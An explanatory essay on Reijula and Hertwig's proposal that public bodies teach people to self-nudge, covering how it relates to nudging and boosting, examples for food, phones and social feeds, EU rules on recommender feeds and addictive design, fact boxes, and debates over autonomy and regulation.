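# Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect: Reijula and Hertwig's proposal

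## What is self-nudging, and how does it differ from nudging and boosting?

Self-nudging means deliberately rearranging one's surroundings to steer one's later behaviour. A woman who keeps the biscuits on a high shelf because she knows she eats whatever she sees is self-nudging. So is a man who takes the social media apps off the first screen of his phone. People have long done this, but in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Samuli Reijula and Ralph Hertwig (2020) made a newer suggestion, that public bodies should teach people how to do it, using what behavioural scientists have learned about how surroundings influence choice. They call someone who learns to self-nudge in this way a "citizen choice architect".

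The proposal begins with food and screens. Manufacturers design cheap, high-calorie food that sets off surges of pleasure, and phones, feeds and e-mail have created what Reijula and Hertwig, borrowing from the legal scholar Tim Wu, call a "mental itch constantly in need of being scratched". They quote World Health Organization figures showing that 39% of the world's adults were overweight and 13% obese in 2016. In a later review, *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) call such settings "ultra-processed environments" and put the share of ultra-processed food in the average American's calories at 57.9%.

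All this can harm people even if their willpower has not weakened. Children's capacity to wait for a larger reward seems, if anything, to have risen slightly over fifty years. Reijula and Hertwig claim that an amount of self-control that used to be enough no longer is. Obesity figures alone cannot establish this, since they record a result and not its cause, but Reijula and Hertwig also cite research that attributes the rise in obesity mainly to changed surroundings.

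Taxes, subsidies and regulation can also change those surroundings, and Reijula and Hertwig do not want to replace these policies. They focus on what people can do for themselves, but the obvious remedies have limits. Few people who need a phone for work can give it up. In many countries, the law does not let people make binding agreements with their future selves, such as a ban from casinos. Voluntary programmes such as Weight Watchers have mixed results, and many people do not stick to them.

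Reijula is a philosopher at the University of Helsinki. Hertwig, a psychologist, directs the Center for Adaptive Rationality at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The center's policy work starts from the premise that people can make "much better decisions than is often assumed", in the words of the institute's *Boosting decision-making skills*. *Behavioural Public Policy* published their paper online in March 2020 and in print in the first issue of 2022, so other writers date it to either year. Edward Elgar reprinted it in 2023 as a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Nudges and Society*.

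### Nudges, and who understands them

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, including their order, their visibility and the default, which is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any options or changing economic incentives much. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid.

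Their standard example is a school cafeteria. The director of food services puts the healthy dishes early in the line and moves the desserts and French fries away from eye level. Pupils tend to take more of what they come to first, even though every dish is still there at the same price and a perfectly rational pupil would choose as before.

Unlike the director, the pupils may not know why the new layout works, or even that it is new. Bovens (2008) observed in *The Ethics of Nudge* that the psychological mechanisms behind such cases "typically work better in the dark". To find out how much people are usually told, Reijula and Hertwig read all twelve articles, reporting fourteen studies, that a meta-analysis had used to estimate how moving food around affects fruit and vegetable choices. The experimenters never told participants what they had moved or why it should matter. Experimenters have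 their own reasons for keeping participants uninformed, so this is weaker evidence about governments, some of which do publish their methods, as the Obama administration's guidelines required. But publishing an explanation does not get people to read it, and Reijula and Hertwig think the gap in knowledge between policy makers and the public is common.

Self-nudging is meant to close that gap, and Reijula and Hertwig explain how with a story from the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus that the Sirens' singing lures sailors onto the rocks. He wants to hear it anyway, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he orders once the singing starts. He hears the song and still gets home. Circe tells Odysseus about a weakness he did not know he had and gives him a method for dealing with it, but she does not rearrange anything on the ship herself.

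To nudge herself, a person must be aware of a link between her surroundings and her behaviour, and she must know how to break or change that link. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of picking up a chocolate bar while queuing in a supermarket, where its position affects the choice. A person who notices the same effect in her kitchen meets the first requirement, and she meets the second if she knows to store the chocolate out of sight. The kitchen belongs to her *proximate* choice architecture, the part of her surroundings that she can rearrange herself and that a public official can rarely reach.

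In *Creating Citizen Choice Architects*, an essay for Behavioral Scientist, Reijula and Hertwig concede that some self-nudges look painfully obvious but argue that they are still worth teaching because many people do not use them. They add that people who do stumble on a useful trick generally cannot apply the principle to a similar problem. In the paper, they conjecture that some people neglect self-nudges because they blame obesity on the character of obese people and so underestimate how much rearranging a cupboard can help.

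Announcing a nudge does not make it a self-nudge. "Nudge plus", for example, adds a moment of reflection to an ordinary nudge. In one experiment that Herzog and Hertwig describe, people ordering from a hypothetical food delivery service first answered whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then saw a menu with the greenest order as its default. They knew more than the cafeteria's pupils do, but they had not set the default themselves.

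Odysseus having himself tied to the mast is an awkward illustration in one respect, because a nudge leaves every option open. Reijula and Hertwig think such rigid measures are impractical for food or phones, but they allow them. A self-nudger may remove her own options, for example by keeping no alcohol in the house, because this restricts nobody else's liberty. A policy maker who removed the same option from her would no longer be nudging. Reijula and Hertwig call self-imposed hard limits "self-paternalistic" and acknowledge that these have no counterpart among nudges. "Self-nudge" therefore covers more than its name suggests, from a note on the fridge to a drastic change that the person's future self will find hard to reverse.

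### Why the authors count self-nudges as boosts

Self-nudging grew out of Hertwig's earlier research on boosting. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, defined a boost as an intervention that targets people's competences instead of their immediate behaviour and lets them decide whether to use what they have learned.

Training in medical statistics is a typical example of boosting. Suppose 10% of a clinic's walk-in patients have sepsis, and a certain set of symptoms appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. Most people find these percentages baffling when asked how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. The training teaches them to picture 100 patients instead. Ten have sepsis, and eight of them show the symptoms. Of the other 90, nine show the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms have sepsis, or about 47%. When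 Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught people this conversion, they found no drop in performance after 15 weeks.

Saving for retirement shows how the three approaches differ. Thaler's Save More Tomorrow scheme is a nudge: employees agree now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, which hurts less than giving up money they already have, and inertia then keeps them enrolled. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketch a boost, which nobody had yet built, that would teach simple rules, such as dividing savings equally among the available investments, and train people to feel more connected to the older self who will live on the money. In Reijula and Hertwig's example, a self-nudger has part of her salary moved to a separate account that she has earmarked for the purpose.

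| | Nudge | Self-nudge | Other boosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it? | A policy maker or other outsider | The person whose behaviour it steers, once she knows how | Experts design the training; the person applies the skill |
| Must the person understand it? | No | Yes, including why the change works | Yes, at least its aim and how to use it |
| May it remove options? | No, by definition | Yes, but only the person's own | Usually leaves them alone |
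| What motivation does it need? | Little or none | Enough to learn it and set it up, then little | Enough to learn it, and usually some at each use |
| What does it act through? | Surroundings | Surroundings, which the person has learned to change | Mainly skill, sometimes helped by clearer information |

In the Behavioral Scientist essay, Reijula and Hertwig insist that self-nudging is "not the logical extension of nudging", although by the bottom row of the table a self-nudge looks more like a nudge than a boost. Their reason is that people have to be told why a given change works and how to make it, and can then make the change, adapt it or leave it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff had already allowed for this in 2017, when they wrote that the best way to foster a competence is often to redesign people's surroundings or to teach people to do so themselves. In The Decision Lab's interview *Giving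 People The Tools To Nudge Themselves*, Reijula said that he and Hertwig then realised they could turn many nudges into boosts by explaining them.

Whether the label fits depends on where one looks. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose a practical test: take the intervention away, and if behaviour goes back to what it was, the intervention was probably a nudge, whereas if the new behaviour lasts it was more likely a boost. Stop the leaflets and courses on self-nudging, and someone who has grasped the principle can go on arranging her kitchen, as the test demands of a boost. Put the biscuits back on the counter, and she may well go back to eating them, as she would after a nudge. It is the teaching that earns the classification. A person who copies a tip without understanding it has got little more than a nudge that she installed herself. (Whether boosts are also morally better than nudges is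 a separate dispute.)

Combining nudging with boosting has a practical advantage. Every boost requires some motivation and mental effort, and Reijula and Hertwig accept that people who are short of either are unlikely to take up self-nudging at all. For those who do, though, the effort comes early. Someone trained in medical statistics has to use the skill each time a test result arrives, whereas someone who moved the chocolate out of easy reach on Sunday may eat an apple on Thursday night simply because she is tired and it is nearer. Reijula and Hertwig even suggest that a self-nudge such as a default may work "precisely because" motivation and capacity are limited. She can still fetch the chocolate, however, and their argument doesn't guarantee that the arrangement will last the month.

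### Predecessors

In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) described the "little tricks we play on ourselves". People put the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get up to silence it. Some smokers carry no cigarettes and have to beg for them. He had heard of a corporate dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30 or 10 in the morning, soon after breakfast, and later served people only what they had ordered. He wrote that such people behave as if they were two people contending for control. In a 1983 Tanner Lecture, he argued that decision theory explains how to satisfy the preferences one has. When values the person disapproves of are liable to take over, he thought a theory of "self-command, or self-management" was needed as well.

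Schelling was especially interested in rules. He advised anyone who must sit for an hour in front of a bowl of salted peanuts not to eat the first one, because eating none is easier than stopping at five. That rule depends on the person obeying it while the bowl stays on the table, whereas a self-nudger would rather move the bowl. Reijula and Hertwig draw a similar contrast, saying that self-nudges emphasise the external choice architecture and should ideally rest on research into which changes are effective. The contrast is not sharp, since Schelling's alarm clock would count as a self-nudge by any definition. Reijula and Hertwig mainly add the appeal to evidence and the plan to teach self-nudging.

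Behavioural therapists had for years taught a method called stimulus control, which is very close to self-nudging but comes from a different line of theory and evidence. A cue that regularly precedes a rewarded behaviour comes to trigger it, so the therapist helps the patient change the cue. For overeating, this can mean using smaller plates, not watching television at meals and not buying processed food. Therapists also use the method for insomnia and substance abuse, and patients are meant to manage the cues themselves once treatment ends. Reijula and Hertwig add techniques from research on nudges and aim to reach far more people than therapists treat. For instance, they suggest that the millions of appointment reminders British health services already e-mail could link to a fact box, a short, plain summary of what a self-nudge does, how it works and what evidence supports it.

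Others had thought of turning nudges on oneself before Reijula and Hertwig. Bovens had imagined a dieter who rearranges his fridge so that the carrots are in front, though Bovens doubted that picking the carrots would then be a fully autonomous act. In *I nudge myself*, Torma, Aschemann-Witzel and Thøgersen (2018) used the word "self-nudging" for what they found among a small group of Danish subscribers to a company's organic meal boxes, who had discovered the method without instruction. Torma told Schrøder (2018), in an article for Aarhus University, that the subscribers were protecting themselves from the moment in the supermarket when the organic chicken lies next to a much cheaper conventional one. She also saw a business opportunity for companies in self-nudging. Reijula and Hertwig knew of this earlier work and claim only that, as far as they could tell, nobody had yet systematically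 proposed using self-nudging in public policy.

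## How can people redesign their homes, devices and feeds?

Reijula and Hertwig sort self-nudges into four groups, adapted from earlier classifications of nudges. Their examples are illustrations they had not tested, so the case for each one depends on the mechanism by which a small change is expected to alter behaviour.

### Four kinds of self-nudge

People probably know reminders and prompts best. These help when someone has a goal but does not have it in mind at the moment she could act on it. A woman who worries about the climate effects of her diet can stick a chart of the emissions from different protein sources on her fridge, where she will see it just before she decides what to cook. A driver can tape a note to the car door handle telling him to open the door with his far hand, which makes him turn and look back for cyclists. Reijula and Hertwig expect such notes to become superfluous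 as the behaviour turns into routine. (People may also stop noticing the note before that happens.)

Framing changes how a person describes a choice to herself without changing the options. The main example is reward bundling, an idea from the psychiatrist George Ainslie. A woman wakes to miserable weather and has to choose between jogging and another hour in bed. If she compares only those two hours, she stays in bed. But she can also ask whether she wants to be someone who keeps fit in all weathers or someone who runs only when it is pleasant. If she believes today's choice is the best predictor of her later ones, staying in bed also means giving up the later runs.

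Bundling can work because people discount rewards steeply over the first short delay and less steeply after that, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the jogger divides the value of any reward by one plus the delay in days. An hour in bed is worth 10 points to her immediately. A run is worth 16, but she feels the benefit a day later, so this morning it counts for 8 and she stays in bed. If she instead makes one choice for ten mornings, the hours in bed add up to about 29 (10 + 5 + 3.3 and so on) and the runs to about 32 (8 + 5.3 + 4 and so on), so running is the better choice. The extra day's wait halves the value of today's run but takes only about a tenth off the value of a run more than a week away. Bundling depends on her believing that today's choice predicts the others, and a few mornings in bed would give her good reason to doubt it.

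Reijula and Hertwig start from a classification of nudges that groups framing with priming, which means exposing people to a cue that influences them without their noticing the connection. They think priming is harder to use on oneself but don't explain why. The likely reason is that the person who sets up the cue knows what it is for. If she hangs up a picture to make herself eat less, she will remember why it is there, so it will act as a reminder rather than a prime.

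The third group covers accessibility, defaults and friction. People tend to take what they see first, avoid small inconveniences and leave existing arrangements alone. Someone who finishes chocolate spread too quickly can keep the jar in the fridge. Cold spread is stiff, so she has to wait before eating it, and the craving may pass in the meantime. She can also remove friction from things she wants to do more often, or set a default with a standing order, as the Danish subscribers to organic food boxes did.

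The last group uses social comparison and social pressure. A man who wants to exercise regularly can tell his colleagues and appoint one of them "commitment referee", with the power to make him wear a rival football team's shirt for a day if he fails. He can also choose whom to compare himself with, such as his healthiest friends instead of the average person. Someone who wants to drink less might write himself a note about how his drinking ranks against other people's, but he should look up the figures, because people often overestimate how much their peers drink.

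### Phones and browsers

Reijula and Hertwig can hardly think of a modern setting designed more skilfully to command behaviour than the online world. It is also unusually easy to rearrange. In *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of what psychology can offer internet users, Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020) suggest ways to do this, most of which take a few minutes.

Some changes alter what a person sees first. If her browser opens on a social media site, she starts every session in the feed, even when she came for something else. She can set a good news site as her home page instead, so that she has to decide to go to the feed. On her phone, she can keep maps, the calendar and podcasts on the first screen and put games and social media away in folders. She can go further and delete the social media apps, so that she can reach those sites only from a computer at home.

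Other changes remove the cues that prompt people to check their phones. Kozyreva and colleagues suggest turning off every notification that does not come directly from another person, or allowing notifications only from messenger apps used with friends and family. Switching the screen to greyscale makes any remaining coloured badges less eye-catching. Even a silent phone may be a cue. Kozyreva and colleagues cite research in which the presence of a smartphone reduced people's cognitive performance. Reijula and Hertwig quote the physician Jerome Groopman, who found that silencing his phone was not enough to break his habit of checking it. He left it in another room while he made breakfast, put it in the glove compartment when he drove and carried it in a zipped pocket when he walked.

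Software can add friction too. Freedom and Cold Turkey let people limit their own use or block distractions for a chosen period, and apps such as one sec and Wellspent interrupt people who are about to open a distracting app.

A less obvious suggestion is to receive messages only at set times. The reasoning comes from experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food. How often they pressed depended on the rule for releasing the food, called a schedule of reinforcement. On a fixed-interval schedule, a press brings food once a set time has passed since the last reward, while on a variable-interval schedule that time changes unpredictably. Ratio schedules count presses instead of time, and the number required can be fixed or variable. According to Kozyreva and colleagues, variable-ratio schedules produce the highest response rates, variable-interval schedules moderate and steady rates,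 and fixed-interval schedules the lowest.

Messages normally reach a phone on something like a variable-interval schedule. A friend may write at any moment, so any check may find a message, and it never makes sense to stop looking. If the phone instead delivers everything at noon and at six, the owner still gets every message, but checks between deliveries find nothing. After enough empty checks, she should learn that looking between deliveries is useless, and the urge should shrink to the minutes around noon and six.

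Kozyreva and colleagues claim only that this could "potentially" make messages less addictive. They are right to be cautious, because they have some evidence that unpredictable social rewards affect how people use these services, but they only infer from it that the remedy would work. In four large sets of social media data, people adjusted the timing of their posts to the rewards they received, much as models of animal learning predict. Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, has acknowledged that this line of research inspired its algorithms. The remedy also can work only if the phone holds the messages back. If it merely stops buzzing while messages pile up in the app, someone who checks at half past ten may still find a new one, and the rewards remain as unpredictable as before.

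Feeds are harder to control than messages. Someone who opens a feed only at noon still scrolls past an unpredictable number of dull posts before she reaches a good one, a pattern closer to the variable-ratio schedule of a slot machine. Her timetable limits how often she opens the feed, but the company that runs it still controls what she sees there.

### What users can change in a feed, and what the platform decides

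A user can decide whether to keep an app on her phone, when it may notify her, whom she follows and how long she can use it before a blocker stops her. But the platform decides how to rank posts, whether the page ever ends, whether the next video plays automatically, and which of these features users can turn off. Kozyreva and colleagues warn that settings with little effect can give users a false sense of control. Facebook users, for example, can choose who sees their posts but have very little say in how the company uses what they share. People who feel more in control of their private information may even disclose more of it.

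Users often influence the ranking without meaning to. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a press release of 6 November 2026, describes how the more a person interacts with one type of video, the more of that type TikTok recommends, including videos about sadness or body image. Self-nudging differs from lingering over a video because it means arranging one's own surroundings on purpose.

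Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommender system that ranks content without profiling, meaning without predictions about a user based on her personal data. Article 27 requires the setting to be easy to find and change. A self-nudger can use it to change the default ranking of her feed, provided the platform keeps her choice.

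Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, recounts how the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the option to use Facebook and Instagram without a profiled feed. The option was hard to find and had fewer functions, and both apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved between sections. On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, and that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to preserve users' choice and make the option easy to reach.

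Meta changed the apps for Dutch users on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users did not see the change until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then went to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the case was still pending when Fabbri wrote in July. The order applies only in the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that Meta's apps still worked the old way in the rest of the EU. Self-nudging is supposed to take effort once, at the start, but a setting that lapses every session has to be chosen again each time, usually when the person is least inclined to do it.

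This choice is easy to confuse with another that Meta agreed to offer EU users from January 2026. The other choice concerns advertising, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). It does not change how Meta ranks posts.

A feed without profiling can still be endless. The Commission is pursuing scrolling and autoplay separately, as risks to users' health. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll "rewards" people with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The law firm Schjødt, in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, interprets them as a demand to redesign core features instead of relying on optional controls. In July the Commission reached similar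 preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook.

In November, the European Commission nevertheless proposed mostly optional controls for these features. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, explains that Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, and largely requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in.

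The proposal would give self-nudgers across the EU switches that many of them now lack. But anyone who left the settings alone would keep the endless feed, and people commonly do leave settings alone. Kozyreva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that defaults have a medium-sized effect on what people choose (d = 0.68, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation). They want self-nudging to complement regulation, partly because self-nudging helps only people motivated enough to change their settings. Whether users should have to do this work is a question about responsibility as much as psychology. The switches are also some way off, because Parliament and the member states had yet to take positions in November and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

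### Teaching self-nudges with fact boxes

Nobody knows how many people would use better controls. Fabbri ends with that question, and in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users use existing controls. People can't benefit from a control if they don't know about it or see no reason to use it, and Reijula and Hertwig want public bodies to provide that knowledge. Officials would identify a situation in which people often fail to do what they intend, find a change to their surroundings that could help, and explain it in a fact box. Health services could distribute the boxes with their appointment reminders, and consumer protection offices, charities and apps could distribute them too.

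Fact boxes come from medicine, where they set the benefits of a treatment against its harms in a table that people with no medical training can read. A box for a self-nudge would have five parts: the problem, the self-nudge, the mechanism, the instructions, and the benefits and side effects. For a person who wants to check a social feed less often, it might look like this:

| Part | Text for the reader |
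|---|---|
| Problem | You open the app many times a day, often without having decided to, and later wish you had spent the time on something else. |
| Self-nudge | Put the app out of sight and let yourself open it only at two fixed times a day. |
| Mechanism | Icons and alerts prompt you to check. Because something new might be there at any moment, every check could pay off, and that keeps you checking. If the app opens only at fixed times, checking early gets you nothing, and the urge should weaken. |
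| Instructions | Turn off the app's notifications. Move it off your home screen and into a folder. Set a blocker to allow it from 12:30 to 12:45 and from 19:00 to 19:15. Ask family and close friends to phone if something is urgent. |
| Benefits and side effects | Expected benefit: fewer checks a day. Size of the effect: unknown until someone tests this arrangement. Possible side effects: you may miss news you wanted, switch to another app, or reward yourself with a longer session in the evening. |

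The blocker is essential here. Without it, turning off notifications and hiding the icon would make an early check take more effort, but the check could still turn up new posts, so the explanation in the third row would be false. That row is also the main thing that distinguishes a fact box from an ordinary list of tips, because a reader who understands why fixed times help can apply the idea to e-mail or online shopping without another box.

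The last row is the hardest to fill. Reijula and Hertwig call it "ambitious" and acknowledge that there is little evidence on the benefits or harms of self-nudges, so for now officials would have to extrapolate from research on nudges and related techniques. In their sample box, they explain how to snack less by making if-then plans, such as deciding in advance to buy a banana instead of cake when a colleague suggests coffee. Meta-analyses support such plans, and they report "medium to large effects" on whether people reach their goals. A layperson cannot tell from this how many fewer snacks to expect, although Reijula and Hertwig ask for effect sizes that are easy to understand.

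The sample box lists no side effects either, though Reijula and Hertwig discuss a plausible one elsewhere in the paper. Someone who has resisted the peanuts may feel entitled to another glass of wine, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Reijula and Hertwig suspect that the risk may increase when people nudge themselves successfully, and say the box should warn readers if research confirms this.

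## Does self-nudging protect autonomy better than nudging does?

Critics who say that nudges threaten autonomy may have different threats in mind. In an overview of nudging ethics, Schmidt and Engelen (2020) separate several dimensions of autonomy, including freedom of choice, rational agency and freedom from domination by others. Rearranging a cafeteria leaves pupils free to take the fries, but it may influence them without giving them a reason, and someone else controls the influence. Reijula and Hertwig sort the criticisms of nudging into four groups and argue that self-nudging removes or weakens the problems, though they are much less sure of this for the last group.

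### Hidden influence, reversibility and private life

People often do not know that someone is nudging them, or how the nudge works. Cigarette taxes and helmet laws are more intrusive, but citizens can see them, argue about them and hold the government to account. Moving a dish to influence what people choose involves no persuasion and gives them little to argue about. Reijula and Hertwig answer that nobody influences a self-nudger without her knowledge. She also has to recognise a problem and want to change before she looks for a tool. Riccardo Rebonato, a critic of nudging, values letting people make their own mistakes because they learn from them, and Reijula and Hertwig think this requirement preserves that benefit.

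This is convincing about who is in control but less so about rational agency. When the woman who hid the chocolate on Sunday eats an apple on Thursday because it is nearer, she is not weighing reasons any more than the pupils are. A defender could reply that she did her reasoning on Sunday, and that people often settle later choices in advance, for instance with a standing order. On that view, the arrangement respects her autonomy only as long as she still agrees with her decision.

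Rebonato also doubted that nudges are as easy to escape as their definition requires. People may be able to opt out in principle but hardly ever do so, and he suspected that the nudges that work best are the hardest to reverse. In Hungary, which presumes consent to organ donation, 99.97% of people counted as donors because they had not registered an objection. This figure is inconclusive because most Hungarians may have had no objection, but we also can't tell from it how many knew they could object. Reijula and Hertwig conclude that a nudge people don't notice may be ethically worse than open coercion, which they can at least contest.

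A self-nudger decides for herself how hard her arrangement will be to undo. Hertwig (2023), in *The citizen choice architect in an ultra-processed world*, claims that people can reverse their self-nudges "whenever they wish". That is too strong for the drastic self-nudges that he and Reijula allow. And if she really can fetch the chocolate whenever she wishes, Rebonato's suspicion applies again, because the arrangement may not stop her from eating it. Self-nudging does remove the imbalance of knowledge and power between an unsuspecting chooser and a well-informed official, but she still has to trade effectiveness against reversibility.

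Nudges also rarely reach the home, where many people give in to temptation. A pupil whom the cafeteria steers towards salad may even feel entitled to indulge that evening, an effect called moral licensing. Reijula and Hertwig doubt that officials should arrange anyone's fridge, but people can use the same research to arrange their own. Self-nudging also suits habits such as snacking, whereas many nudges aim at a single decision such as joining a pension plan. A self-nudger can also change course if side effects appear, but this advantage is weak because she first has to notice them, and self-nudging may itself encourage moral licensing.

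### Which preference is the true one?

A nudge should make people better off by their own standards, so the official who designs it has to know what those standards are. Economists often infer preferences from behaviour, but people act on impulse as well as on reflection. Reijula and Hertwig borrow an example from the psychologists Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, in which a man on a diet plans to skip the dessert in a restaurant's set dinner, but eats it when it arrives and later regrets it. Judging only by what he ate, we would conclude that he prefers dessert, even though his plan and his regret suggest that he prefers to go without.

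People who behave in the same way may differ in whether they regret it. Reijula and Hertwig describe a man who loves sweets, knows he will gain weight and thinks the sweets are worth it. They also describe a woman who saves almost nothing because she would rather live fully than long. An official who foresees illness or poverty might think both lack self-control, but both are acting in line with their short-term and long-term goals. A single nudge for everyone would push them towards goals they do not have. Self-nudging avoids this problem because neither of them has to take it up, while a dieter who knows he regrets eating dessert can ask the waiter in advance not to bring it.

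But knowing about the conflict does not tell the dieter which side should win. Advocates of nudging have often assumed that the long-term side should, with some reason, since enduring plans may be central to who a person is. However, misers and people with anorexia also carry out enduring plans with great self-control. Reijula and Hertwig call equating true preferences with long-term ones a "nontrivial conceptual move", and they admit that it is "less obvious" how self-nudging could help here.

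They approach the problem through the work of Ainslie, the psychiatrist behind reward bundling, who does not treat any set of desires as the fundamental one. He describes a person as a population of desires in limited warfare. The desire to drink tonight conflicts with the desire to be fit tomorrow, but both depend on the same body, so they have reason to bargain. A rule such as "no beer before six" works like a treaty that gives the evenings to one desire and the working day to the other. In time, breaking the rule can feel like doing something wrong.

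On this view, people are naturally inconsistent in the face of temptation because they discount the future hyperbolically. Habits, rules and institutions help them become roughly consistent, and Reijula and Hertwig see self-nudges as a further support of this kind. They also hope that people will come to know themselves better by experimenting with their surroundings and learning how their desires respond.

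But this makes it harder to say what self-nudging is for. Reijula and Hertwig offer it mainly as a remedy for failures of self-control, and calling them "failures" already assumes that the long-term desire should win. If no desire has higher standing, the woman who arranges her kitchen on Sunday is favoring the desire she has then over the one she will have on Thursday. Reijula and Hertwig concede that no self-nudge is "perfectly neutral" in this respect. They also worry that an avid self-nudger could become rigid and overdisciplined. They point to *Think Small*, a 2017 self-help book by Owain Service and Rory Gallagher, and say that a life run on repeated milestones and reward schedules would surely lose its spontaneity.

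They nevertheless think that too little self-control causes far more suffering than too much. They quote Schelling's 1985 "personal judgment" that, for most people, the difficulty of making rules they can keep is a bigger problem than the risk of binding themselves shortsightedly. This is plausible as a guess about whole populations, but it doesn't help the minority whose illness is too much control. People who overeat will read a leaflet on keeping food out of reach, but so will people with anorexia, and the fact box would need to warn them.

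Hertwig was less cautious in 2023, when he wrote that an effective self-nudge will "always be in the best interest" of whoever makes it, because the nudger and the nudged are the same person. If "effective" means that the self-nudge changes behaviour as intended, this is false, since a miser who leaves his wallet at home to stop himself buying lunch can succeed and be worse off. If it means that the self-nudge serves the person's interests, the claim is true by definition and offers no reassurance. Herzog and Hertwig later wrote only that a self-nudge is "more likely" to meet the person's needs, which is easier to defend because people usually know more about their own goals than officials do.

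### Does it matter whether self-nudges are boosts?

Reijula and Hertwig class self-nudges as boosts, so doubts about the moral standing of boosts apply to self-nudges too. In *Nudge versus Boost*, which concerns boosting in general, Sims and Müller (2019) argue that nudges and boosts cannot be distinguished in a way that is both non-circular and morally significant. The circularity might arise if boosts are defined as interventions that respect autonomy, since recommending them because they respect autonomy would then only repeat the definition. To avoid this, one could distinguish the two without mentioning autonomy, for instance by saying that boosts build competences and nudges change behaviour, but one would then have to show that this difference matters morally.

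Some cases are hard to place on either side of that line. When a health authority's leaflet explains a medical test by counting patients instead of quoting percentages, Herzog and Hertwig call it a short-term boost, while Sunstein counts the disclosure of information as an "educative" nudge. The authority shows its readers the same respect whichever label is used.

Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, is just as sceptical of the labels, which he thinks academics invented for "marketing purposes". He argues that a policy's category does not make it morally better, and that one has to look at the policy's details. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answer that labels indicate the assumptions behind a policy and help to orient policy makers. Labels may do this, but that does not answer Bovens's moral argument.

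A self-nudger makes the change herself, knows about it, understands why it works and can usually undo it. These facts count in favour of her autonomy whether or not self-nudging is called a boost. By the same reasoning, an official nudge that people know about, understand and can easily undo deserves most of the same credit.

Critics do not seem to have asked whether officials still steer people when they choose which self-nudges to teach. Under Reijula and Hertwig's plan, officials would identify the behavioural problem and design the remedy. The sample fact box describes the problem as an inability to overcome an unhealthy snacking habit, but someone who is happy eating sweets does not have that problem. Reijula and Hertwig call self-nudges a "menu of solution ideas", and a menu is itself choice architecture. If a ministry published fifty boxes on eating less and saving more, and none on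 working less, it would influence which parts of their lives people think they need to change.

This steering is milder than a hidden nudge, because the reader can ignore the box or apply its lesson to something the ministry never thought of. It could be milder still if the box explained how the same technique can serve opposite aims and left the choice to the reader. In one of Reijula and Hertwig's examples, fundraisers can raise more money by describing a donation as an exceptional expense, because donors then think less about what it does to their budget. Someone who wants to give more can describe her donations to herself in that way, and someone who gives more than she can afford can treat them as ordinary expenses. It would also help if charities and consumer groups wrote their own boxes.

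### Does teaching self-nudges distract from regulation?

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein (2022) raise a different objection, which has little to do with manipulation. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, they argue that policies aimed at individuals get in the way of better ones. The i-frame treats a policy problem as one of individual behaviour, while the s-frame treats it as one of the system people live in. Chater and Loewenstein did most of their own policy research in the i-frame and now think this was a mistake. They criticise individual-level policy in general, though most of their examples are nudges.

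They begin with disappointing results from Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who analysed all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, and found an average effect of 1.4%. Trials published in academic journals averaged 8.7%, and selective publication explained about 70% of the difference.

Chater and Loewenstein worry more that individual remedies draw support away from regulation and taxes. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), people who merely heard about a possible green-energy nudge became less supportive of a carbon tax. Their support rose when the researchers told them how little the nudge would achieve. According to Chater and Loewenstein, corporations have exploited this effect for decades by promoting individual remedies while lobbying against regulation. They compare such companies to slum landlords who blame their tenants'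 illnesses on poor hand-washing. In their analogy, well-meaning behavioural scientists then design a campaign for soap, which weakens the pressure for decent housing.

The evidence for this crowding-out is only suggestive. One meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite found that environmentally friendly behaviour reduces support for environmental policy only slightly, and a study of recycling had mixed results. In the study closest to self-nudging, Werfel (2017) asked randomly selected households in Japan to report what they did to save energy. This made them less supportive of a carbon tax, apparently because they came to see individual action as more important relative to regulation. Self-nudgers also act on their own behalf, so the same could happen to them. But they also learn how strongly surroundings affect behaviour, which might make them keener to regulate those surroundings.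 It would take an experiment to find out which effect is larger.

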